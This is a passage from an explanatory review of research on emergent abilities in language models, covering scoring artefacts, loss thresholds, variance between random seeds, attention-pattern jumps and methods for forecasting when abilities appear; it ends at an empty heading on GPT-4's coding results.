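The jump in multiple-choice accuracy comes from a threshold rather than from multiplying probabilities, since each answer is a single choice. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a model whose probability for the correct option rises from 0.01 to 0.45 on every question. Its accuracy may still be zero, because a wrong option can still have a slightly higher probability. A small further improvement would then raise accuracy to 100 per cent.

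The example produces a sudden jump because the correct option takes the lead on every question at the same model size. In a real test, some questions are easier than others, so the correct option takes the lead at different sizes and average accuracy rises gradually. A threshold can make the average jump only if the model passes it on many questions at about the same size. It may therefore explain a jump in multiple-choice accuracy, but it produces one less reliably than multiplying the chances of getting each part of a long answer right.

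Schaeffer and colleagues tested it on Google's LaMDA models, whose outputs were available through BIG-bench. They chose tasks where multiple-choice accuracy had jumped, rescored them with the Brier score, and found that the jumps disappeared. Berti and colleagues note that the test covers only three tasks, and that a task on Swahili proverbs had no jump to begin with. Other researchers later reported jumps that remain under the Brier score.

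The paper also suggests that some jumps might be flukes. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 measures and about 10 model families, a few combinations will look dramatic by chance. Schaeffer and colleagues put the number of combinations at about a million, but their figures multiply to 88,000. Chance could well explain a jump on a BIG-bench task with few questions, but it cannot explain GPT-3's rise from 8 to 80 per cent on 2,000 sums.

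### Jumps made on purpose

In the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues reversed the procedure and tried to create sudden abilities by changing only the scoring. They used models that process images, in which, as far as they knew, nobody had reported such abilities.

One experiment used autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and then rebuild it. As the networks grew, the average error fell smoothly. The team then invented a measure that counts only the images with an error below a fixed cut-off. For certain cut-offs, the score stayed low for the smaller networks and then rose sharply.

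In another experiment, transformers labelled handwritten characters. Their accuracy on single characters improved gradually as the models got larger. When the team gave credit only for labelling a whole series of characters correctly, the curve became much steeper and resembled a published jump on the MMLU exam. The same change in scoring had a similar effect on a simpler type of network that reads handwritten digits. If such a network's accuracy on single digits rises from 80 to 95 per cent, its score for getting ten out of ten right rises from 11 to 60 per cent.

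These experiments show that a scoring rule alone can produce a jump when the underlying improvement is gradual, but not that scoring produced the jumps in language models. The resemblance between the curves is weak evidence that it did, because a real change inside a model could produce a curve of the same shape.

### Smooth in hindsight

Even if rescoring produces a smooth curve, the jump may still have been impossible to predict. In the LessWrong discussion, one participant argued that researchers had chosen accuracy before they knew how it would change with scale, while the critics had chosen edit distance afterwards to make a known jump disappear. Anyone can straighten a rising curve in hindsight by relabelling its axis, but it is hard to know in advance which relabelling will work for the next ability.

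Another participant replied that partial credit is a natural idea that people would have thought of without any dispute over emergence. This participant also made the testable prediction that edit distance and the Brier score would continue to show gradual progress on most new benchmarks. The first participant asked what anyone had successfully predicted with these measures so far.

The charge of curve-fitting is too harsh for edit distance, which counts wrong tokens and has no settings that the critics could have tuned to each curve. The demand for a forecast is harder to answer, because the paper's experiments used existing models and jumps that were already known. Wei made the same distinction in his reply, writing that a smooth substitute measure would be "very significant" if it helped to predict the score that people care about, but that he had seen no substantial evidence of this for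 exact match or multiple-choice accuracy.

Even a good substitute measure has to be precise. Suppose that researchers extrapolate from small models and expect the next one to get each of five tokens right with a probability of 0.7. If they are off by up to 0.05, its accuracy on the full answer could be anywhere from 12 to 24 per cent. The relative error grows with longer answers. The Windows on Theory post adds that people often do not know what steps a task requires until someone has solved it, so they would not know which probabilities to measure.

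For anyone worried about dangerous abilities, whether an ability's arrival can be predicted matters more than whether it is gradual. One participant in the discussion compared the claim that models will suddenly learn to hack competently at 10²⁸ FLOP of training compute with the claim that they will suddenly do so at an unpredictable level. The participant found the second much more worrying, because a known threshold leaves time to prepare. Later researchers have tried to forecast such thresholds, with mixed results.

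### From the paper to the publicity

The wording of the claim changed between versions. An early abstract, reproduced at the start of a copy of the LessWrong discussion, described existing claims of emergence as "creations of the researcher's analyses, not fundamental changes in model behavior". The May 2023 preprint stated that the choice of measure was "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. In the version published at NeurIPS that year, this wording became "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities". The published abstract concludes that emergent abilities "may not be a fundamental property of scaling AI models".

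In the published paper, Schaeffer and colleagues also write that nothing in it should be read as claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities, a disclaimer that was already in the preprint. They discuss a rival explanation, in which the scaling law itself bends at certain sizes, and accept that it could be true of some abilities while theirs is true of others. Yet the published version kept a figure caption that attributes emergent abilities to the researcher's choice of measure, without a "may" or "some".

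The title is a question, but many readers took it as a statement. The paper won one of the conference's outstanding paper awards, and its title probably helped it reach so many readers. One participant in the LessWrong discussion thought the paper made a reasonable point but called the title and abstract "overclaiming clickbait". In March 2026, slides by the ReFORM Reading Group at Stanford gave "no" as the paper's answer to whether emergent abilities are real, but the published text supports something closer to "not always".

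Stanford's own publicity made the strongest claims. Ten days after the preprint appeared, the university's institute for AI research, HAI, published *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), which told readers that they need not worry about accidentally stumbling onto artificial general intelligence. One heading read "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable". The article quoted Schaeffer as saying that the mirage exists only because of the programmers' choice of measure, and that if general AI emerges, "we should be able to see it coming".

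The evidence for this came from two kinds of arithmetic problem, a few LaMDA tasks, a count of published jumps and some image experiments. None of it involved a forecast. Arithmetic problems also have an answer key, so a tester can count the correct digits. There is no agreed way to give partial credit for general intelligence, and the paper does not propose one.

The following year, a public letter on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, *Why science fiction scenarios of AI's emergent behavior are likely to remain fictional*, drew a similar conclusion. Its author cited the paper and was sure that people would see dangerous behaviour coming "from far away" and have plenty of time to stop it. But gradual improvement gives warning only if someone measures it. In 2020, Brown and colleagues had the smaller GPT-3 models' answers, including the wrong digits, but published only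 the share of answers that were completely right.

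## Jumps that remain under continuous measures

Several teams have since reported jumps that remain when researchers use a continuous measure, such as the probability that a model gives to the right answer. These jumps should have disappeared if all-or-nothing scoring had produced them. Some occur while a single model trains, and others occur between finished models of different sizes.

### A threshold in the pre-training loss

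Wei and colleagues had plotted scores against training compute. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted them against pre-training loss, because size and compute had turned out to be poor indicators of what a model has learned. For instance, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model, trained with less compute than GPT-3 but on more and better-filtered text, scored higher on MMLU.

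The team, from the company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the largest took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train, more than GPT-3. They saved a copy of each model (a checkpoint) about every 43 billion tokens and tested each one on twelve benchmarks.

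On eight benchmarks, including trivia questions and reading comprehension, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. These four were MMLU, C-Eval (a collection of Chinese exam questions), GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. A loss of 2.2 means that the model typically gives the right next token a probability of about 0.11. Models of different sizes with the same loss got about the same scores. The team also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens each, and all stayed near chance on these four benchmarks.

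A threshold in the loss implies a threshold in size. For a fixed amount of training text, Du and colleagues use the scaling law

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where N is the number of parameters and N₀ is a constant. If the ability appears at a loss of η, the smallest model that has it is the one with

N = N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

Training on more text lowers the loss at every model size, so a smaller model can reach a loss of η. This may partly explain why the thresholds that Wei and colleagues listed differed between model families.

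Du and colleagues redefine an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss. This definition does not require a sudden change, and in their curves the scores climb gradually past the threshold. The climb would be even more gradual if plotted against model size, because at the rate Kaplan and colleagues measured, lowering the loss from 2.2 to 2.0 takes about 3.5 times as many parameters. The results are therefore stronger evidence that a later rise cannot be predicted from a flat stretch of scores than that the rise is steep.

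Two of the four benchmarks contain the same word problems in different languages, and the other two are similar exams, so their shared threshold is less surprising than Du and colleagues found it. The threshold of 2.2 applies only to this family of models, because the loss depends on the tokeniser and the training text. The team confirmed with two other families, LLaMA and Pythia, that scores on easier tasks follow the loss. They could not check the thresholds in those families, because even the largest Pythia model was at chance on MMLU and GSM8K, and LLaMA's developers had released no checkpoints.

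### A better Brier score without any skill

Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures to test whether scoring by accuracy had created the threshold. The probability of the correct option began to improve only once the loss was below the threshold. The Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make jumps disappear, began to improve earlier, as one would expect if the models had been improving gradually all along.

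Du and colleagues replied that a better Brier score need not mean any progress. Suppose that each question has four options and that each option is correct equally often. One model ignores the question and always gives option A a probability of 1. Its Brier score is 0 when A is correct and 2 otherwise, which gives an average of 1.5. Another model also ignores the question but gives every option 0.25. Its score is always

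(0.75)² + 3 × (0.25)² = 0.75

So the score can fall by half without the model learning anything about the questions. More generally, if a model's probabilities q₁ to q₄ have no connection with the right answer, its expected score is

0.5 + q₁² + q₂² + q₃² + q₄²

A model that is guessing can score no lower than 0.75, which it gets by giving every option equal probability. While the score is above 0.75, an improvement may mean only that the model has become less confident in its guesses. Before the threshold, the models in this experiment scored no better than 0.75.

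However, a model that scores above 0.75 may still have some skill. A model that is always certain and is right 40 per cent of the time scores 1.2, although its accuracy is well above chance. Du and colleagues' conclusion still holds because accuracy and the probability of the correct option also stayed at chance level before the threshold.

They also reinterpreted the LaMDA results in which Schaeffer and colleagues had seen jumps disappear. They thought the smallest model's Brier score on the Swahili proverbs was too low, and suspected that Schaeffer and colleagues had divided each score by the number of options. Uniform guessing would then score 0.25 with two options, 0.1875 with four and 0.16 with five, and only the largest model did better than that. If they are right about the division, the smooth curves mostly show models approaching the score of a uniform guess, not steadily gaining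 skill. Skill could still have grown steadily, because an overconfident model can have some skill and score worse than a uniform guess.

Du and colleagues scored GSM8K only by exact match. A correct final answer depends on several steps, so multiplying the chances of getting each step right could still explain the flat stretch. Their evidence against a scoring artefact comes from the two exams.

### Two hundred runs at each size

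Du and colleagues trained each of their models only once. In a 2025 study, revised in February 2026, Zhao and colleagues examined what happens when researchers repeat a run with different random seeds.

They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. To make success on longer sums possible, they labelled the positions of the digits and had the models write the answers backwards. They varied the number of layers and, separately, the number of attention heads per layer, each from 1 to 12. At each size they trained models from 200 seeds.

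At many sizes, the runs split into a group with high scores and a group with low ones. The share of runs that got more than 20 per cent of the sums right mostly rose gradually with size, as did the average score of those runs. But the most common score jumped from low to high once successful runs outnumbered failed ones. A researcher who trained one model at each size would probably get scores near the most common ones and so see a jump.

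The table shows how this works with invented numbers. Laboratories A and B each train one model at every size.

| Model size | Share of runs that succeed | Score of a failed run | Score of a successful run | Average of many runs | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2 | 60 | 8 | 2 | 60 |
| 2 | 30% | 4 | 68 | 23 | 4 | 68 |
| 3 | 50% | 6 | 76 | 41 | 6 | 76 |
| 4 | 70% | 8 | 84 | 61 | 84 | 84 |
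| 5 | 90% | 10 | 92 | 84 | 92 | 92 |

Laboratory A's first three runs fail and its last two succeed, so its score jumps from 6 to 84. Laboratory B is lucky every time and sees a steady rise. With these numbers, about 57 per cent of laboratories would see a single jump like A's, and about 41 per cent would see the score fall at least once from one size to the next. Only about 1 per cent would see a steady rise like B's. A single jump is therefore the most likely result, even though the chance of success rises by the same amount at every step.

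Zhao and colleagues found real examples of both patterns in another task, where a model had to count from one number to another. One seed produced a sharp jump and another almost a straight line, but these were the extreme cases among 250 seeds. The same seed also gives models of different sizes unrelated starting parameters, so the curve for one seed is a series of separate draws, like a laboratory's column in the table.

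On the counting task, the average score first fell and then rose as the models got wider. The average among successful runs rose throughout, while the share of runs that succeeded dipped. Researchers who trained only a few models might have concluded that extra width made the models worse at counting.

Some changes in these experiments were not gradual. Highly successful runs at addition first appeared when models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, and they immediately performed far better than the other runs. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity that the task requires. Most runs succeeded only at larger sizes, so estimates from single runs would put the minimum too high. It is hard to judge how abrupt the change was, because layers can only be added whole and going from two to three is a 50 per cent increase.

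Brown and colleagues also trained only one model of each size, so a repeat of the GPT-3 experiment might have put the jump in three-digit addition at a different size. The seed probably mattered less for GPT-3 than in Zhao and colleagues' tests, though, because three-digit sums were probably closer to its training data. Zhao and colleagues tested sums longer than any in the training data, and earlier work had found that seeds matter less when the test resembles the training. In the counting task, all the one-layer models counted almost perfectly up to the lengths in their training data and failed beyond them.

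### Scoring the weakest digit

Exact match could exaggerate the difference between the two groups. By the formula p^L, a model that gets each of 40 digits right with a probability of 0.95 solves 13 per cent of the sums, and one with a probability of 0.99 solves 67 per cent. Zhao and colleagues therefore also used a continuous measure. For every sum, they took the loss on the digit where the model did worst, and then averaged over all sums:

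error = average over sums of (the largest loss on any token of the answer)

The model received the correct preceding digits each time, so a mistake on one digit would not affect the next. The loss on each token changes continuously with the model's parameters, and so does the largest of these losses. The measure therefore has no cut-off at which a small improvement could count as a success.

They used the largest loss instead of the average because averaging over the digits would have hidden the rare mistakes. Suppose a model gives the right digit a probability of 0.99 in 39 places of a 40-digit answer and 0.01 in the other. Its average loss is 0.12. A second model that gives the right digit a probability of 0.88 everywhere has almost the same average, 0.13. But if both always write the most probable digit, only the second gets the sum right. The largest loss is 4.6 for the first model and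 0.13 for the second.

Measured this way, the runs still formed two groups at the sizes where accuracy had shown two, which answers the objection that a scoring cut-off created the groups. But a single bad digit still determines the result, as it does with exact match. A run in the failing group might have learned to write most of the digits correctly, which edit distance would have shown. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training has two distinct outcomes, but not that the failed runs learned nothing about long sums.

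### Partly rebuilt language models

Because training dozens of large language models from scratch would have cost too much, Zhao and colleagues took existing Qwen2.5 models, replaced the parameters of the last attention layer and the output layer with random numbers, and continued training on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture with the half-billion-parameter model.

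When MMLU questions made up 5 per cent of the mixture, most of the 80 models scored near zero on the MMLU test. At 10 per cent, the models split into a group scoring near zero and a group scoring 25 per cent or above. When MMLU questions made up more than 20 per cent, all the models scored around 25 per cent or higher. A larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, consistently reached this score when MMLU questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture.

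A score near zero is worse than guessing and means that the model did not give one of the permitted answers. The two groups therefore differed mainly in whether the models had relearned the multiple-choice format, although some models in the higher group had also recovered some knowledge. The format is unlikely to explain Du and colleagues' threshold, because their models already scored 25 per cent before the threshold and improved from the start on a reading test with a similar format.

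The losses on MMLU answers also formed separate groups. For the 10 per cent mixture, a statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution (p < 0.001). The models' training losses, however, had one smooth peak, with no gap like the one on MMLU. This is hard to reconcile with Du and colleagues' claim that models with the same loss perform equally well. The claim may hold for the broad trend but not for individual runs near a threshold, where chance matters most. Rebuilding part of a finished model may also produce more varied results than ordinary training does.

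The same team found the clearest split in a grammar task, where small models learned to turn statements into questions. The training examples fit two rules, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front or moving the main one. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move," moving the main auxiliary gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" and moving the first gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Most of the 80 six-layer models got 100 per cent of such sentences right, while some got none. The models that got none had learned the wrong rule, which worked on every question in their training data. Three-layer models mostly scored about 70 per cent and did not apply either rule consistently.

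### Newly learned attention patterns

Zhao and colleagues compared models after training. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined what happens at the moment an ability appears. They used the Pythia models, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training, and studied five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten runs of each.

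The tasks were very simple, and each required a model to predict the next token of one prompt. In one, the model saw a sequence of digits, then the same sequence without its last digit, and had to supply the missing digit. The others were to complete a word that had appeared earlier, continue a numbered list, and decide whether a sentence about John and Mary should end with "John" or "Mary".

Baherwani and colleagues counted an ability as present when the right token was the most probable one. This is a cut-off, so they also tracked the probability itself. It stayed very low for much of training and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. For most of training, the checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, which is less than 1 per cent of the run but still about 2 billion tokens. The timing of the jump varied between runs. Some of the smaller models never learned to repeat the digits,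 but all ten runs at 160 million parameters did, as did all ten at 410 million. Larger models learned earlier on average.

The jumps coincided with changes in the attention heads. For each token, an attention head assigns weights that determine how much information it takes from each earlier token. Before the jump in the digit task, two of the important heads spread their weights fairly evenly. Afterwards, one concentrated on the previous token and the other on the token to be copied.

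To test whether these patterns caused the improvement, the team ran the same prompt through the last checkpoint before the jump. They replaced the attention weights of one head with those from the next checkpoint, left everything else unchanged, and measured how much the probability of the right token rose. They did this for every head, then replaced the weights of the 16 most influential heads together, which recovered most of the improvement. The earlier checkpoint must therefore have already contained most of what the task required, apart from the right attention weights.

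This is stronger evidence than a coincidence in time, but it applies to individual prompts. The team chose the 16 heads by their effect on one prompt, then used the same prompt to demonstrate that effect. For other prompts of the same kind, the jump came at different times and involved some different heads. In the copying task, the sets of 16 heads for two prompts shared an average of 23 per cent of their combined members, compared with 5 per cent expected by chance. A benchmark that averaged over many such prompts would probably rise more gradually than the probability for any one of them.

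An artificial task shows why a model might learn an attention pattern all at once. Baherwani and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 16 random bits followed by 16 more. Each later bit depended on whether three particular earlier bits contained an odd or even number of ones. A model that has found only two of the three still has just a 50% chance of predicting the result, so being partly right does little to reduce the loss.

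In this task, the loss on each later bit stayed flat for a long time and then dropped, at a different time for each bit. One drop occurred just as two attention heads together first attended to the right three bits. When the team added a bias towards the correct bits to the attention weights, the model learned the task almost immediately. With eight relevant bits instead of three, the model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without the bias but succeeded in under 1,000 steps with it. Longer inputs also made learning harder.

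Models with more attention heads learned faster, perhaps because each head is another chance to find the pattern. This could explain why larger language models acquire such abilities earlier. But adding layers did not help with the artificial task and often made the results much worse, so parameter count alone does not determine how quickly a model learns.

### Sudden changes behind a smooth average

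Abilities could appear suddenly during training even though the training loss falls smoothly, because many small jumps at different times can add up to a smooth curve. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such jumps in a 9-million-parameter model learning to add three-digit numbers.

Their method divides up the change in loss in two ways. It treats every token of every answer separately, and it attributes the change on each token to movements of the model's parameters in particular directions. The contribution of one direction between two checkpoints is roughly

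(slope of the loss in that direction) × (distance moved in that direction)

with a correction for curvature. Kangaslahti and colleagues used directions in which the loss curved most strongly at various points in training. For each direction, they then grouped tokens whose loss had changed at similar times.

Grouping the tokens by their ordinary loss curves mostly separated them by the position of the digit in the answer. Digits that depended on a carry made up at most 51 per cent of any group. With the new method, they made up 97 per cent of one group. So carrying left a distinct trace in the training that was not visible in the loss curves themselves.

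Kangaslahti and colleagues also reported that 35.5 per cent of their groups had a "hidden breakthrough" after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off. Grouping by ordinary loss curves revealed none. But their formula places a breakthrough wherever a curve accelerates most, and even a gentle curve has such a point. The figure therefore shows that many groups were still changing late in training, but not how sharply. The graphs are better evidence of sharpness, since some curves for single directions change suddenly.

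The team found a sudden change in part of what the model was learning, while its performance on the same tokens changed much more smoothly. A sharp change in one direction does not mean that the model suddenly became able to carry, because movements in other directions also affect the loss on the same digits and can offset it. The team also removed tokens from a direction if movement in that direction made the model worse at predicting them, which excluded nearly half of the tokens on average.

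They obtained similar results with a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group of tokens with a simple grammatical description. One group, for example, contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

Gradual changes can also produce sudden ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, describes experiments on induction heads. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help the model predict that the token that followed it will follow again. In a study by Olsson and colleagues, induction heads formed within a narrow window, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. A continuous measure of in-context learning, the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th,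 changed abruptly in the same window. The overall loss showed only a small bump.

In other experiments the survey describes, many attention heads developed this behaviour gradually, and the sharp change came from their combined effect. A jump in a continuous measure therefore does not prove that any single part of the model changed suddenly. Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure explains some but not all reported jumps. They consider it an open question which of the remaining jumps reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

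### Jumps in time and jumps in size

Wei and colleagues' claim was about finished models of different sizes, while the jumps Baherwani and colleagues reported occurred during a single model's training. The jumps are a different kind of evidence, because an ability could emerge suddenly in every run where it appears and still become more common only gradually as models grow.

For example, suppose an ability appears at around step 200,000 in small models and around step 60,000 in larger ones, with large differences between seeds. If training ends at step 143,000, as it does for Pythia, most of the small models will finish without the ability and most of the larger ones will have it. At sizes in between, the share of runs that acquire it in time will rise gradually. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern across sizes, and it would appear even if each run acquired the ability within a single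 checkpoint interval.

Du and colleagues plotted checkpoints and finished models on the same axis, so their threshold applies to both training time and model size. But the models' exam scores rose gradually past the threshold, unlike the probabilities in the Pythia experiment. One likely reason is that the scores were averaged over thousands of questions. If a model learns to answer different questions at different times, the average will rise slowly even if the probability of each right answer jumps.

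### From small models to frontier systems

Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the systems that prompted the dispute. The largest Pythia model in Baherwani and colleagues' study was trained with less than 1/400 of GPT-3's compute. Zhao and colleagues' language models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and were not trained from scratch for the experiment. Du and colleagues trained a model with more compute than GPT-3, but only once, so their study provides no evidence about how results vary between seeds at that scale.

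These results come from small models, but they are enough to refute the claim that all jumps come from discontinuous scoring. If that were true, the two groups of addition models should have merged under the continuous error measure, and the Pythia probabilities should have risen steadily, but neither happened. The results cannot show how many of the abilities on Wei's list appeared in the same way, because few researchers have repeatedly trained models as large as those in which the abilities appeared, or published their checkpoints.

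It is also unclear how much the random seed matters in frontier systems, the most capable current models. On the tasks these teams studied, larger models mostly succeeded more reliably, so a frontier model is very unlikely to fail to learn something as simple as copying a sequence of digits because of an unlucky seed. Harder abilities at the edge of what such a model can learn might still depend on chance. Testing this directly would require repeating some of the world's most expensive training runs. The experiments also left out the further training that developers give frontier models after pre-training, such as reinforcement learning.

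The simplicity of the tasks is a further limitation. Copying a digit may depend on a few attention heads, while finding a flaw in a large program requires many skills. If a model needs all of them, it may not succeed until it learns the last one, even if it learned the others long before. If it can sometimes succeed with some of them, its score may rise gradually even if it learned each skill suddenly. Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to more sophisticated abilities, and Du and colleagues caution that larger models may not have new thresholds.

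## Whether the appearance of an ability can be predicted

An ability can appear suddenly at a point researchers predicted, or improve gradually in a way they failed to predict. Berti and colleagues describe a study of each kind in their survey.

Gu and colleagues (2025) trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies. When the biographies made up less than a critical share of the text, the models memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Above that share they began to learn, and the sharp change also appeared in the loss. Gu and colleagues derived a formula for where it should occur. The frequency that a fact needs in the training text falls with model size M in proportion to

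1 / M^(α+1)

where α is the exponent in the scaling law for web text. If the formula holds, a model twice as large can learn facts that are a little less than half as common.

Sun and Wang (2025) analysed published scores for two sets of models, one of 1,186 and the other of 4,569. None of the twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition as model size increased. But gains became unpredictable beyond about 7 billion parameters on the easier benchmarks and about 84 billion on the harder ones. The models came from many developers who used different data and training methods, so some of the irregularity may have little to do with size. Pooling so many different models could also hide a sharp transition within one model family.

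Wei and colleagues' claim that nobody can predict emergent abilities by extrapolating from smaller models therefore needs its own test, whatever the shape of the curves.

### How the prompt moves the threshold

A forecast of a model's abilities has to specify the method of testing. In a 2023 paper, published in 2024, Lu and colleagues examined how far emergent abilities depend on solved examples in the prompt. According to Berti and colleagues, Lu's team tested models from four families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) on 22 tasks. The team separated the effect of the examples from that of instruction tuning, which is further training in following instructions.

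Without examples, the models did only marginally better than guessing on all but two tasks. The exceptions were a test of knowledge about Hinduism, which relies on memory, and a grammar test with nonsense words, which relies on knowledge of language. Lu and colleagues concluded that in-context learning, memory and linguistic knowledge could explain the abilities that others had called emergent. They thought instruction tuning raised scores without producing genuine reasoning.

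These results are good evidence that the threshold for an ability depends on both the model and the prompt. The same model can be below the threshold without examples and above it with them. But examples do not make this difference on every task, since GPT-3 solved most two-digit additions without any.

One objection is that in-context learning is itself an ability that grows with scale. If so, Lu and colleagues have traced many thresholds back to one that they haven't explained. This might still help a forecaster, who could track one ability instead of twenty tasks.

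Berti and colleagues also object that newer models have made the study out of date. They cite OpenAI's o3, which scored 87.7 per cent on a test of doctoral-level science questions. The score shows that testing the 2023 models without giving them examples was a poor guide to what developers would later achieve. But OpenAI trained o3 much further after pre-training, so the score does not show what such a model could do with pre-training alone.

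### Sampling until an answer passes

If small models all score zero, there is no trend to extrapolate. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, tried to find one by letting the models answer each question many more times. Their method, PassUntil, keeps sampling answers until a fixed number r are correct, usually one or two, and records the number of attempts K. The estimated success rate is

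PU = r / K

PassUntil has a model attempt a problem until it succeeds or reaches 100,000 attempts. A model that solves a problem once in 2,000 attempts would almost certainly score zero on a single try, but PassUntil can detect its ability and distinguish the model from one that succeeds once in 500.

The estimate is too high on average when successes are rare. If the true rate is one in a thousand and sampling stops at the first success, the estimate 1/K, where K is the number of samples drawn, averages nearly seven in a thousand. If sampling continues until the second success, the estimate 2/K averages about two in a thousand. The forecasts and the measured scores share this bias, so it matters less when comparing them than when interpreting the scores.

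To extrapolate, Hu and colleagues assumed that the loss on every token of the right answer falls towards zero by a power law with the same exponent. The success rate is then

PU(N) = exp(−c · N^(−α))

where N is the number of parameters and c and α are positive constants. Taking logarithms twice gives

log(−log PU) = log c − α · log N

which is a straight line when plotted against log N, even if the success rate seems to jump on an ordinary graph.

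The team trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. They fitted the line to models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and used it to forecast the largest model's score. The tasks were writing short Python functions (HumanEval), answering a set of questions about dates, and the puzzle of naming a film from emojis. They made one forecast from the overall score and another by fitting each question separately, because models improve on easy questions sooner than on hard ones. For questions that the small models almost never solved, the second forecast also used the loss on the correct answer.

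| Task | Measured success rate | Forecast from overall score | Forecast question by question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.99% | 9% too high | 0.05% too low |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.28% | 21% too high | 3% too high |
| Dates | 0.35% | 9% too high | 2% too high |
| Emoji films | 0.26% | 9% too low | 19% too high |

The errors in the table are relative to the measured rate. The paper's abstract gives only the smallest error, 0.05 per cent, which was probably luck, since there were eight forecasts in all. The question-by-question forecasts had an average error of about 6 per cent and did worse than the simpler method on the emoji puzzle.

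An average error of 6 per cent is impressive for success rates this low, but the forecast covered only a small increase in scale. The largest model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and used about 2.6 times as much compute. PassUntil also does not work for multiple-choice tests, where guessing succeeds a quarter of the time and hides any small improvement.

Hu and colleagues examined eight BIG-bench tasks that test in-context learning with unusual patterns. On five of them, success rose faster with scale than the formula predicts. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded, so there were too few data points to judge. In-context learning therefore seems to improve with scale, which supports the objection to Lu and colleagues, but an ordinary scaling law would have underestimated how fast.

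The team proved that if success at each step of a task follows the formula, the need for several steps cannot explain this acceleration. The easy steps improve first, and the hardest step then limits the whole task, so growth slows relative to the line. They suggested instead that a model may have two internal mechanisms for the same task, one that works better in small models but improves slowly and another that starts out worse but improves quickly. The scores of small models would then reflect only the first mechanism, and a forecast based on them would miss the second.

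A curve based on two mechanisms fitted the scores better, but it has four adjustable constants instead of two. Each task had only 20 questions, and Hu and colleagues call their check of the hypothesis superficial. If the hypothesis is right, though, more precise measurements of small models would not be enough to predict when the second mechanism takes over.

### Bringing the threshold forward by fine-tuning

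Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, addressed the harder case in which every available model performs at chance. They found that fine-tuning a model on a task makes the ability appear at a higher pre-training loss, and so in a weaker model. With more fine-tuning data, the ability appears in still weaker models.

Their method works backwards from this shift:

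1. Take checkpoints of a small model that are all at chance with an ordinary few-shot prompt.
2. Fine-tune each checkpoint several times, using different amounts of data from the task.
3. For each amount, find the loss at which the scores start to rise.
4. Fit a curve to show how this threshold moves as the amount of data shrinks, and extend it to the handful of examples in a few-shot prompt.

They describe the scores with a line that is flat and then bends upwards:

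score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is the pre-training loss, E the threshold, B the score before the threshold and A the slope after it. The threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D through

E(D) = k · (log D)^a + C

where k, a and C are constants. In practice the team fitted both formulas to all the scores together.

They used checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter version of OpenLLaMA, an openly available model. The versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters had already passed the threshold on four benchmarks, so the forecasts could be checked against their scores. The benchmarks were MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA, which asks common-sense questions, and CoLA, which tests whether a sentence is grammatical. All four forecasts were within 0.1 of the true threshold, measured in loss.

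That margin is generous, because lowering the loss from 1.9 to 1.8 takes about three times the compute at the rate Kaplan and colleagues measured. A forecast could misjudge the necessary compute by that factor and still count as a success, although many of the actual errors were much smaller.

The team tested how far ahead the method works by repeating the forecasts without the later checkpoints. They counted a forecast as successful if its error was at most 0.1. They then compared the training compute of the best model used in the forecast with that of the first model past the threshold.

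| Benchmark | Compute needed to pass the threshold, relative to the best model in the forecast |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

These are the earliest successes, but a GSM8K forecast that used more compute than the earliest successful one narrowly failed. Snell and colleagues also already knew the true thresholds when they compared different formulas on the same four benchmarks, so testing on new tasks would give a better estimate of the typical error.

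They made one forecast whose outcome they did not know. APPS is a set of difficult programming problems, and the three LLaMA 2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, solved at most 0.16 per cent of them. They estimated the threshold at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. Checking the forecast would require a much larger model trained on the same data as LLaMA 2. Success by another large model would not confirm the forecast, because better training data could have moved the threshold.

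The method also needs training examples of the ability. These are easy to get for school mathematics but may not exist for a new or dangerous ability. Snell and colleagues add that fine-tuning may work less well when a task combines many skills, such as work that takes many steps. They do not know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It may speed up a change inside the model or bring out an ability that was already there.

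### The forecast of GPT-4's coding results

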